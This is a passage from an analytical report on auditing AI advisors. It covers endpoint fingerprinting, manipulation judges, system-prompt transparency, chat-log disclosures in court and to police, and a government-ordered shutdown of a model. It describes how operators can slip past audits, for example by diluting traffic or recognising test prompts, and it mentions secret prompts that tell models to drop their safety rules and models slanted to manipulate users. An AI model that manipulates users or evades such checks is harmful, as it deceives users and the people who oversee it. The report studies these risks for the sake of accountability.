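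Users caught all these changes because the effects were obvious and spread across many conversations. Grok's replies were also public, so people could compare them, while chats with most advisors are private. A slant confined to one topic would probably draw no complaints.

There is already a hint of this in Grok's history. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed milder than before even after xAI removed the February instruction, although xAI said it had not changed the prompt again. The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment of the output, but outsiders had no way to find out.

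### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

Statisticians have a standard method for deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied it to open-weight models hosted by companies. A tester can download the weights of these models and run a reference copy.

The tester starts with the assumption that, for every prompt in the test, the endpoint and the reference copy give each possible answer with the same probability. This is the null hypothesis, which the tester tries to disprove by collecting answers from both. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and collected about ten answers per prompt from each.

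The next step is to reduce all this text to one number. Gao and colleagues scored the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same character. The test statistic is

*D* = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two samples)

If both samples come from the same model, an answer from one is as similar to the other sample as to its own, and *D* is close to zero. Suppose the prompt asks for a coin flip, and count two answers as similar (1) if they match and as different (0) if they don't. The reference copy answers "heads" 80% of the time and the endpoint 60%. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two endpoint answers with probability 0.52, and one of each with probability 0.56. Then

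*D* = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08

Chance alone also moves *D* away from zero, so the tester needs a threshold. The tester can set one by mixing the two samples, dividing them at random into two new groups, recalculating *D*, and repeating this a thousand times. If fewer than 1% of these random divisions produce a *D* as large as the original, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

In trials with models the researchers had deliberately altered, the test caught the alteration a median of 77% of the time. They then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, all serving versions of Meta's Llama. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and eleven endpoints failed. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the usual 16-bit version. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's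 original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was. Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test (Liang co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses).

Quantization, a hidden watermark in the text or a badly implemented setting can change the answers, so a failed test doesn't mean that a company cheated. But customers had little chance of knowing about such changes, since only two of the nine companies disclosed any.

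### Simpler tests and cleverer operators

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several simpler methods, including asking a model what it is. Models usually gave their family name but not their size or whether the operator had quantized them, and a system prompt beginning "You are LLaMA" often made other models identify themselves as Llama. Software trained to recognise a model's style can tell different model families apart very well, but it did no better than chance at telling a model from its own quantized version. Benchmarks hardly helped either, since a large Llama model scored 78.2% on a widely used exam and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

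Exact comparison fails for the opposite reason, because it is too strict. Cai and colleagues set several services and their own copies of two models to always pick the likeliest next word, which should remove all randomness. Across 100 questions, the services' answers never exactly matched the local ones, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A test requiring exact matches would therefore have failed every service, including any run honestly.

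An operator that wants to avoid detection has further options. It can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. It can also replace the model on just some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution and writes the endpoint's answers as a mixture,

*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*

where *P* is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, *R* that of the cheaper one, and ε the share of requests that go to the cheaper one. ChatGPT's openly announced router also produces a mixture, so an outsider may be unable to tell routing from cheating. When a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers, Cai and colleagues found, the equality test raised an alarm hardly more often than it would for an honest endpoint.

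*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder to evade. It takes 100 prompts from real conversations, so the operator can't easily recognise them, and sends each one to the endpoint only once. The tester's own copy of the model answers each prompt 100 times. Each answer is scored by how unlikely its words are under that copy, and the endpoint's answer is ranked against the other 100. An answer that scores higher than 95 of them gets a rank of 0.95. If the endpoint runs the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test checks whether they are.

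This test can also detect hidden instructions. Zhu and colleagues added secret system prompts that told models to ignore their safety rules, and varied the share of requests that included them, from none to all. Averaged over those shares, the test caught the prompts 86% to 90% of the time. It caught 4-bit quantization 39% to 64% of the time and mostly missed 8-bit quantization. But the secret prompts were extreme and changed the models' answers to almost everything.

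On live services, the rank test flagged a small Llama model at two companies, Nebius and Novita. A Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face passed, although the older equality test failed it every time because each answer was missing a space at the start, which shifted every character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, the older test rarely failed the model.

Honest operators choose different settings for randomness and repetition, and many add a default system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, introduces the newest of these tests. It set the alarm thresholds of all the tests high enough to tolerate such choices. With 200 requests, neither of two earlier tests, the equality test and the rank test, then had any power to detect an operator that replaced the model on 10% of requests.

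TokenRhythm's own test measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. An operator's settings shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for the common shift and then counts the answers that still stand out. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints serving the advertised model. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials. In one of the other trials, where the substitute was an older release of the same model, the test never detected it.

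The test is of limited use for detecting steering because it counts an undisclosed system prompt as a legitimate setting, which is partly how it keeps its rate of false alarms low. It is meant to catch operators that save money by using a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* similarly excludes changes that don't increase the operator's profit when it bills by the amount of text. An operator that wants to promote a clinic or a candidate can keep the expensive model and edit the prompt.

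### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models usually don't give a random number when asked for one. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used this to identify models. When asked many times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and GPT-4o's answers were spread over 42, 37 and 57.

Bruckner wrote ten such tasks, including random letters, cities and animals, favourite colours and a coin flip. He gave each one to the models in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times. In July 2026 he tested 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies. The 326,047 answers cost him $34.44, or about 21 cents a model.

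A model's fingerprint is the set of 40 distributions of its answers, one for each task and language. Bruckner compared two fingerprints by averaging a standard measure of distance between distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

These two groups overlap a little, so a strict cut-off rejects some genuine models and a lenient one accepts some impostors. Bruckner reports an equal error rate (the rate at the cut-off where both mistakes are equally common) of 7.3%. With only eight of the 40 distributions, or about 120 one-word questions, it rose to 10.6%. These figures come from comparing a model with itself on the same service. Fingerprints taken from one hosting company were less reliable for checking another.

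Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosting companies that claimed to serve the same model. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The largest distance was 0.72, for a small Llama model at Cloudflare and Parasail. Even GPT-4 differed by 0.39 between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI's own service. Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two halves of one model's answers usually are to each other. He stresses that none of this proves fraud, since updated weights or openly permitted quantization could also explain it.

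An error rate of 7.3% sounds low, but the value of an alarm also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 endpoints and 5% of them, or 50, are serving a different model. The test catches about 46 of these. It also raises a false alarm for about 69 of the 950 honest ones. Then

P(substituted | alarm) = 46 / (46 + 69) = 0.40

so six in ten alarms accuse an honest operator. If a third of endpoints deviated, roughly as Gao and colleagues found, about 86% of alarms would be right. Repeating the test helps too. If the errors were independent, a second alarm for the same endpoint would raise 40% to about 90%. They may well not be independent, though, because an honest operator with unusual settings will look just as unusual the next time.

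The method also leaves out many of the models people care about most. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because their final word comes from a different process. He also excluded some flagship chat models because they seemed to do hidden work before a one-word reply. His survey covered one marketplace, and he did not measure how fingerprints change over months.

### Closed models and changed instructions

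All these tests need a trustworthy reference. Anyone with enough hardware can make one for an open-weight model and use it to check the companies that host the model, which also helps people who never download it. Someone who runs the model locally doesn't need these tests, since they can choose the file and write the system prompt themselves.

For a closed model, the reference has to come from the company that owns it, which is enough to test resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. Of 24 endpoints at three such services, 11 failed a fingerprint check and three more deviated substantially. The official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions on a medical exam correctly, while what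 the resellers sold as the same model answered about 37% correctly.

Nobody outside the company can test the official service in the same way. *KBF* (2026), another fingerprinting study, collected its references for 16 commercial endpoints through OpenRouter with the supplying company fixed, so it had to assume that those companies were honest. A tester can compare an official endpoint's answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. That would reveal a change, but operators often update their models for good reasons, and the comparison would not detect an advisor that had been slanted from its first day.

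Fingerprints mainly test the weights, so they may miss instructions in a system prompt. For example, an instruction to speak well of a merger whenever someone asks about it would hardly affect which animal the model names when asked for a random one. To find the instruction, a tester would have to ask about the merger, and so would already need to suspect something.

### Looking for hidden aims in the answers

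Testers could instead look for signs of manipulation in the answers. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) studied how well language models can do this. It defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", including commercial and political manipulation, false claims of consensus, deliberate vagueness and emotional pressure.

They first tested models already in use, with five prompts per category that they wrote to provoke the behaviour. Every model they tried produced at least one example, but this is weak evidence that anyone intended the behaviour. One of their examples of commercial manipulation came from a very small DeepSeek model, which garbled a question about cars and wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet".

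The main experiment is more informative because the researchers knew the right answers. They used simple instructions to make two open-weight models manipulate users on certain topics and behave normally on others, and collected answers to 4,000 prompts, half of them manipulative. The manipulation was open and fitted into a single reply, so it should have been easy to spot. Other models judged each exchange. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 which kind of manipulation to look for, it missed 12% of cases and wrongly flagged 10% of clean answers. Most judges did clearly worse without that hint, which a real auditor often wouldn't have.

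| Judge, with no hint | Manipulative answers missed | Clean answers flagged | Alarms that are right if 50% of answers are manipulative | If 5% are | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 81% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 88% | 28% | 7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 94% | 46% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 60% | 7% | 1% |

The last three columns are calculated from the error rates, using the same arithmetic as for Bruckner's test. GPT-5.4, the newest of these judges, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. Giving the judges all ten definitions at once helped only partly. Better judges will no doubt come along, but they would need a very low false alarm rate. If 1% of answers are manipulative and a judge catches 73% of them, at least half its alarms will be right only if it flags no more than about 0.7% of clean answers.

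Judging single answers may be the wrong approach. The Value Leakage experiments instead repeated a question with one detail changed, and that method would work for any company, party or product that a tester suspects the advisor of favouring. It can't detect favouritism that nobody thinks to test for, or an instruction that applies only to certain users.

### Published prompts, proofs and resident assessors

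Because outside tests have these limits, the more promising checks require the operator's cooperation. The easiest is to publish the system prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released Grok's full prompts, and that Anthropic published those for Claude's apps and had committed to logging changes. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Anthropic's texts left out descriptions of Claude's tools, and its published updates did not apply to the API.

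A published prompt is only the operator's statement about what it runs, as the missing text in Grok's history showed. Testers could partly check that statement. Anthropic sells its models through an API as well as in its own app, so a tester could put the published prompt into the API and compare the answers with the app's. The missing tool descriptions would make the comparison less reliable, but if Anthropic published those too, an unexplained difference would be a good reason to ask questions.

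A zero-knowledge proof would be much stronger. The operator publishes a commitment, a short code that it could have computed only from one particular set of weights. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer from the user's question. The user's device can check the proof without learning the weights. The commitment could also cover the system prompt, so the operator could not change a line without being detected. The proof would guarantee that testers and ordinary users were getting the same weights and prompt, which no fingerprint can do, but it would not show whether either was slanted.

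The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported proofs for language models with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, but Cai and colleagues still described the extra work as substantial in 2025. Proofs probably take less computation now, but an advisor has to reply within seconds and may use a far larger model. Hardware attestation needs much less computation, but users then have to trust the chip's maker.

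Operators can also give outside evaluators internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

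People inside the company could in principle read the system prompt that is running and the record of who changed it and when. That would settle questions that thousands of test prompts can't. So far METR has used its access for other things. Its reports that autumn examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and how well OpenAI monitored the AI agents it uses internally. These safety questions have little to do with whether an advisor's answers favour a sponsor, a political party or the operator itself. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report on its research, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

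Bank examiners also have a legal right to be on site, while these assessors depend on agreements with the companies they assess. To allow a check on steering, the agreements would have to cover the consumer products and provide continuous access, since an operator can change a prompt minutes after an assessor has read it.

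## What court files and company reports show about stored conversations

Outsiders can learn some of what an operator does with users' questions from court files and from the reports operators publish about government demands. Testing the advisor's answers does not show this. Judges can order an operator to hand over its records in a lawsuit, but a court file exists only where somebody sued or prosecutors brought charges. Operators decide most of what goes into their own reports, so these have gaps too.

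### From search logs to chat logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 of its users for research. It had replaced every user name with a number. Within days, Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the *New York Times* worked out that user 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people with the surname Arnold, and "numb fingers". AOL apologised and took the file down, but other people had already copied it.

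No single search gave her away. Each clue reduces the number of people who fit, and a few ordinary ones are enough. Suppose a log shows that someone in a town of 10,000 is a woman, is 62 and keeps bees. If half the town is female, one person in 80 is that age and one in 200 keeps bees, then

10,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/200 ≈ 0.3

so the town probably contains nobody else who matches. (This treats the clues as independent, which they aren't quite, since beekeepers are probably older than average.)

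A chat log usually contains more information about a person than a search log. People type a few words into a search engine, but they explain their situation to an advisor, argue with the reply and add what they left out. The Decoder reported that OpenAI warned that ChatGPT logs often run to more than 5,000 words and may include addresses or passwords. The defence lawyer Michael Price told Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), for *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, that a full conversation leaves "no guessing at what your thought process is". Abdalla (2026) writes in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* that operators may also keep their software's inferences about a user. An assistant connected to somebody's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords.

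Removing the names from such a log therefore protects people less than it seems to, and a language model can now do detective work that once took two reporters. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 guess people's age, income, home town and other traits from their Reddit posts. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time.

### Reading a million chats without opening one

Operators have good reasons to study what people use an advisor for, and they can do so without an employee reading the chats. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI in *How People Use ChatGPT*, using about 1.1 million conversations. They excluded users who were under 18 or had refused to let OpenAI train on their chats. Software removed identifying details from the messages, and a language model then labelled each one, for example as work-related or not. The researchers saw only the labels.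 The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. For part of the study, the researchers also linked users to information about their jobs, but they could see results only for groups of at least 100 people.

OpenAI has since released monthly statistics made in a similar way, covering July 2024 to December 2025.

Unlike that method, which needs somebody to choose the labels beforehand, Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) finds the topics itself. A Claude model writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to omit private details. A second program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the similar ones. Claude then gives each group a title and a description. The system drops groups that come from too few accounts, has a model check the rest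 for anything that could identify a person, and sorts what remains under broader headings. Analysts can browse from a broad heading such as "software development" down to a particular kind of bug.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the method on thousands of invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used it to find and block a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search rankings.

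These safeguards would have protected Thelma Arnold, but they protect only individuals. An operator can profit from knowing what a whole region fears a month before an election without knowing anyone's name. The original conversations also stay in the query log until the operator deletes them, regardless of what the analysts can see.

### The *New York Times* and the deleted chats

The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. It alleges that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on *Times* articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. Any proof would be in ChatGPT's answers, including those that users had since deleted.

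On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI told the public on 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*, so for about three weeks people deleted chats without knowing that OpenAI had to keep them. The duty ended on 26 September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). The *Times* continued to demand a particular set of data from April to September.

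The two sides also disagreed about how many chats the newspaper's lawyers could see. In July the *Times* and the other plaintiffs asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted but said they would keep asking for more. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Wang rejected that proposal. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* lists the protections he relied on: the limited size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and an existing protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with each other's documents.

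On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). This brought the total to 108 million, the figure Christakis (2026) gives in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* Neither order appears to have been overturned.

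The total is more than 400 times the number of telegrams that US marshals seized in Chicago in 1861, and almost all of the chats come from people who have nothing to do with the case. The disclosure is less alarming than AOL's, because AOL put its file on the internet for anyone to download, whereas these chats go to lawyers and their experts, who work under a judge's restrictions. But AOL also relied on removing names as a safeguard. OpenAI opposed the orders, so the episode is little evidence of bad intentions on its part, but a magistrate's order overrode its promise to delete a chat within 30 days.

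What a court can order depends on what the operator still has. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, lists the retention periods that applied that autumn. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if users refused to let it train on them, and for five years otherwise. Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default. User feedback could stay stored for three to ten years, even after users closed their accounts. An operator can also make storage a condition of using a particular model, as Anthropic did by requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5.

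Most court cases involving chats are much smaller, and the operator often plays no part in them. Waldvogel and De Vynck reported that the *Washington Post* had found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. In one, a teenager sued companies over social media addiction, and the companies filed questions he had asked ChatGPT about his father. In another, a student in Missouri let police search his phone, and they found that just before 4 a.m. he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know he had smashed up some cars. Price said most people consent to such searches. A local model removes only the operator's copy of the chats, so it would not have helped either of them if it had saved the chats on the same device, where investigators or lawyers could look.

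### Counting government demands

OpenAI publishes the number of demands for user data it gets from governments and police. The figures below come from its half-yearly *Report on Government Requests for User Data* and, for 2026, from its web page *Trust & transparency*. Content means users' messages and ChatGPT's answers. Non-content data includes names, email addresses and payment details.

| Half-year | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
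|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 8 | 29 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| January–June 2025 | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

In two years, content requests grew 18-fold and non-content requests 21-fold. ChatGPT's weekly users grew a little over sixfold, from 140 million in January 2024, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), to 900 million in late February 2026. Requests per user therefore roughly tripled. Audience growth can't explain the latest rise, because non-content requests almost tripled in six months while the audience hardly changed. Investigators seem to be learning that the records exist and that OpenAI will produce them.

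Requests in the first half of 2026 totaled only 794, fewer than one for every million weekly users.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, 146 of the 224 non-content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. The rest were not necessarily all refusals, since OpenAI may have had no data to give for some of them. OpenAI disclosed conversations from 11 accounts in the first half of 2024, 17 in the second half of 2024 and 84 in the second half of 2025.

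Anthropic gets far fewer government requests. It reported none of any kind for the first half of 2025. For the second half, its *Government Requests Report* lists two content requests, covering eight accounts, and 20 non-content requests. Anthropic complied with both content requests and seven of the non-content ones. The report also lists seven preservation requests. In the United States, such a request can make an operator keep an account's data for 90 days while the agency gets a warrant or subpoena, so a suspect who deletes a chat during that time may remove it only from their own screen.

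The biggest gap in these tables is the number of national security demands. US law lets companies publish the number of these secret demands only as a broad range, and OpenAI reported 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025. It received 309 other requests in that half-year, so the true total could be anywhere from 309 to 558. Anthropic waits a year before publishing its range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024.

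The table also omits demands from private litigants, because OpenAI (2026) handles them through a separate process. It leaves out cases in which the operator acts first, too. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material, which passes reports on to the police. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. OpenAI made about 160 of these reports for every government request in the table.

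### From a prompt back to a person

In October 2025 a court in Maine unsealed a warrant that sought to identify a person from their ChatGPT prompts, whereas most warrants request the records of a known suspect. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, reported that federal agents had been trying for a year to identify the administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT to an undercover agent and shared some prompts and answers. The agents then asked OpenAI for the name, address and payment details on the account that had entered the prompts, along with its other conversations. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

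In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, the lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn considers this warrant proper because agents already had strong evidence against the person they were looking for, and the prompts and lengthy answers were distinctive enough to match a single account. A vaguer request would be a problem. Suppose the police wanted the names of everyone who had asked ChatGPT a fairly ordinary question in a given week, and one user in 100,000 had asked it. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that makes 12,000 people, of whom perhaps one is the culprit. Police have already obtained warrants of this sort for Google searches. A list of people who searched for a street address might lead them to an arsonist, but also to party guests and a pizza delivery driver.

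OpenAI's policy says a request must "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, which should rule out most speculative requests of this kind. Nobody outside the company knows how it would apply the rule to a prompt that matched several accounts. After receiving many warrants for the location history of everyone near a crime scene, Google stopped storing that history for Android users. This protects them more reliably than a rule about requests, because Google no longer has the data to search.

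### When the operator calls the police

OpenAI's software scans conversations for signs of danger and passes the worrying ones to trained staff, who may report the user. Google and Meta also tell users that people may read some of their chats. Few users seem to expect this. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has tested the plaintiffs' figure.

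The strongest argument for human review comes from the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose owner had been writing about gun violence. Staff reviewed the conversations and banned the account, but they found no credible and imminent plan and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the owner, who was 18, killed eight people, five of them children at the local secondary school. Sam Altman said he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The province's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient".

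Nobody knows whether calling the police in June would have prevented the attack eight months later. OpenAI had already found the account and read the chats, so better surveillance wouldn't have changed anything. It didn't call because the case fell below its threshold for contacting the police. In the month of the attack, it told the Canadian government that it had relaxed the threshold, and it can now report people who haven't named a target, a means or a time.

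OpenAI now regularly reports people to law enforcement, with more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). At least one earlier referral looks clearly right. In May, OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida man who had spent months describing how he would rape and murder his former girlfriend. Local police found that he had also been sending her menacing anonymous texts. He pleaded guilty and got eight years' probation.

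Other cases are harder to judge. OpenAI also reported a Brazilian farmer for discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. A court might have been right to keep him away from the boy, but he spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer says OpenAI gave investigators his questions without ChatGPT's answers. In September a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic reported her, and police arrested her for making written threats. Some laws against threats assume that the threat reached another person, and it isn't obvious that Claude counts as one.

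OpenAI has not said how many of its 200 referrals led to arrests, or how many concerned people who were only venting. As with the fingerprint tests, even a very low error rate could produce a lot of false alarms. Imagine that 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are really planning violence, that OpenAI catches 90 of them, and that it wrongly reports just one in ten million of the others. That would be 120 innocent people, and

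90 / (90 + 120) = 0.43

so more than half the reports would be mistaken. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. They do show that a count of just over 200 referrals is compatible with a system that is mostly wrong.

Users can't learn much from the operators' rules either. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. OpenAI was the only company to state that people decide whether to make a report, or to limit reports to imminent risks of violence against others. That limit appears in a safety notice, but OpenAI's privacy policy also allows it to share data with governments to protect property, and the company doesn't say which document prevails. Anthropic's terms also allow reports about serious harm to property.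 None of the six companies listed the facts that lead to a report or promised to tell users after making one.

This uncertainty could itself do harm. Someone frightened by violent thoughts may be just the person who ought to talk about them, and may stop if the police could be listening. The evidence for such a chilling effect comes from two studies of government surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much the US government was monitoring online, visits to privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and so did Google searches for words that people thought might attract attention. Neither study looked at AI advisors. People may worry less about a company than about an intelligence agency, but a Wikipedia page view also reveals much less than a confession. As of August 2025, OpenAI was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, which removes one of the worst reasons for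 staying silent, but only for users who know about it.

Cheon and colleagues would generally allow reports only when a person has judged that someone identifiable is in imminent and serious danger. They would also allow them when a user is clearly preparing an attack, for example by buying a gun for it, even if no date or target is known. This seems about right, though it might not have covered Tumbler Ridge. We can't tell because OpenAI has not published what the account's owner wrote.

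No operator can report a conversation with a local model, or one encrypted so that the operator can't read it. This protects people who are only venting, but also people planning an attack. How much this would reduce safety depends on how often reports are right. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including error rates. The most useful figure would be how often the police found something beyond the chat itself, as they did with the anonymous texts in Florida.

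## Cases of blocked, limited and withdrawn access

Lost access is easier to document than uses of an operator's other powers, because users notice within minutes when the operator cuts them off but rarely find out that it has read their questions or slanted the advisor's answers. The reason for a cutoff is harder to establish, because a government order, a security policy and a commercial decision can all produce the same error message.

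### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners to use for defending computer systems.

Three days later, on a Friday at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a government licence. The ban also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being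 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

An IP address doesn't show a user's nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone that evening because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Americans lost access to a model that the order allowed them to use. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, described a global shutoff as the easiest option for a service whose customers all share the same machines.

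Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so most people could continue with a somewhat weaker advisor. Businesses whose software called Fable 5 through the API faced more disruption. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients to look for software that automatically switched to the newest model, and for internal tools that might give a foreign employee indirect access to it.

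News reports differed on the government's reasons. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, said Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Bloomberg and Reuters had both seen the letter, and their accounts could both be right if it named a danger without giving evidence that these models posed it.

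The evidence seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested their findings and concluded that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that such a narrow problem did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that this standard would prevent every leading developer from releasing anything new. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

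The administration said Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic has given the more detailed public account, but it had a strong incentive to play the problem down.

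Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The June order may have been further punishment, but nothing public proves that it was. Later that month, the government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model, which makes a real security concern more plausible.

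The order's legal basis was doubtful too. An export control expert told Reuters that Lutnick had relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the Commerce Department had never used. Other experts pointed out that people use these models remotely, and the export regulations do not control remote use. Anthropic complied at once and negotiated, so these doubts did not help restore users' access.

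Kessler said at the hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve a private letter telling a company that it needs one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through such letters. This power is much like that of Pettit's doorkeeper, who could shut a door without anyone else's consent.

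### How access came back

A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the public version, stayed offline.

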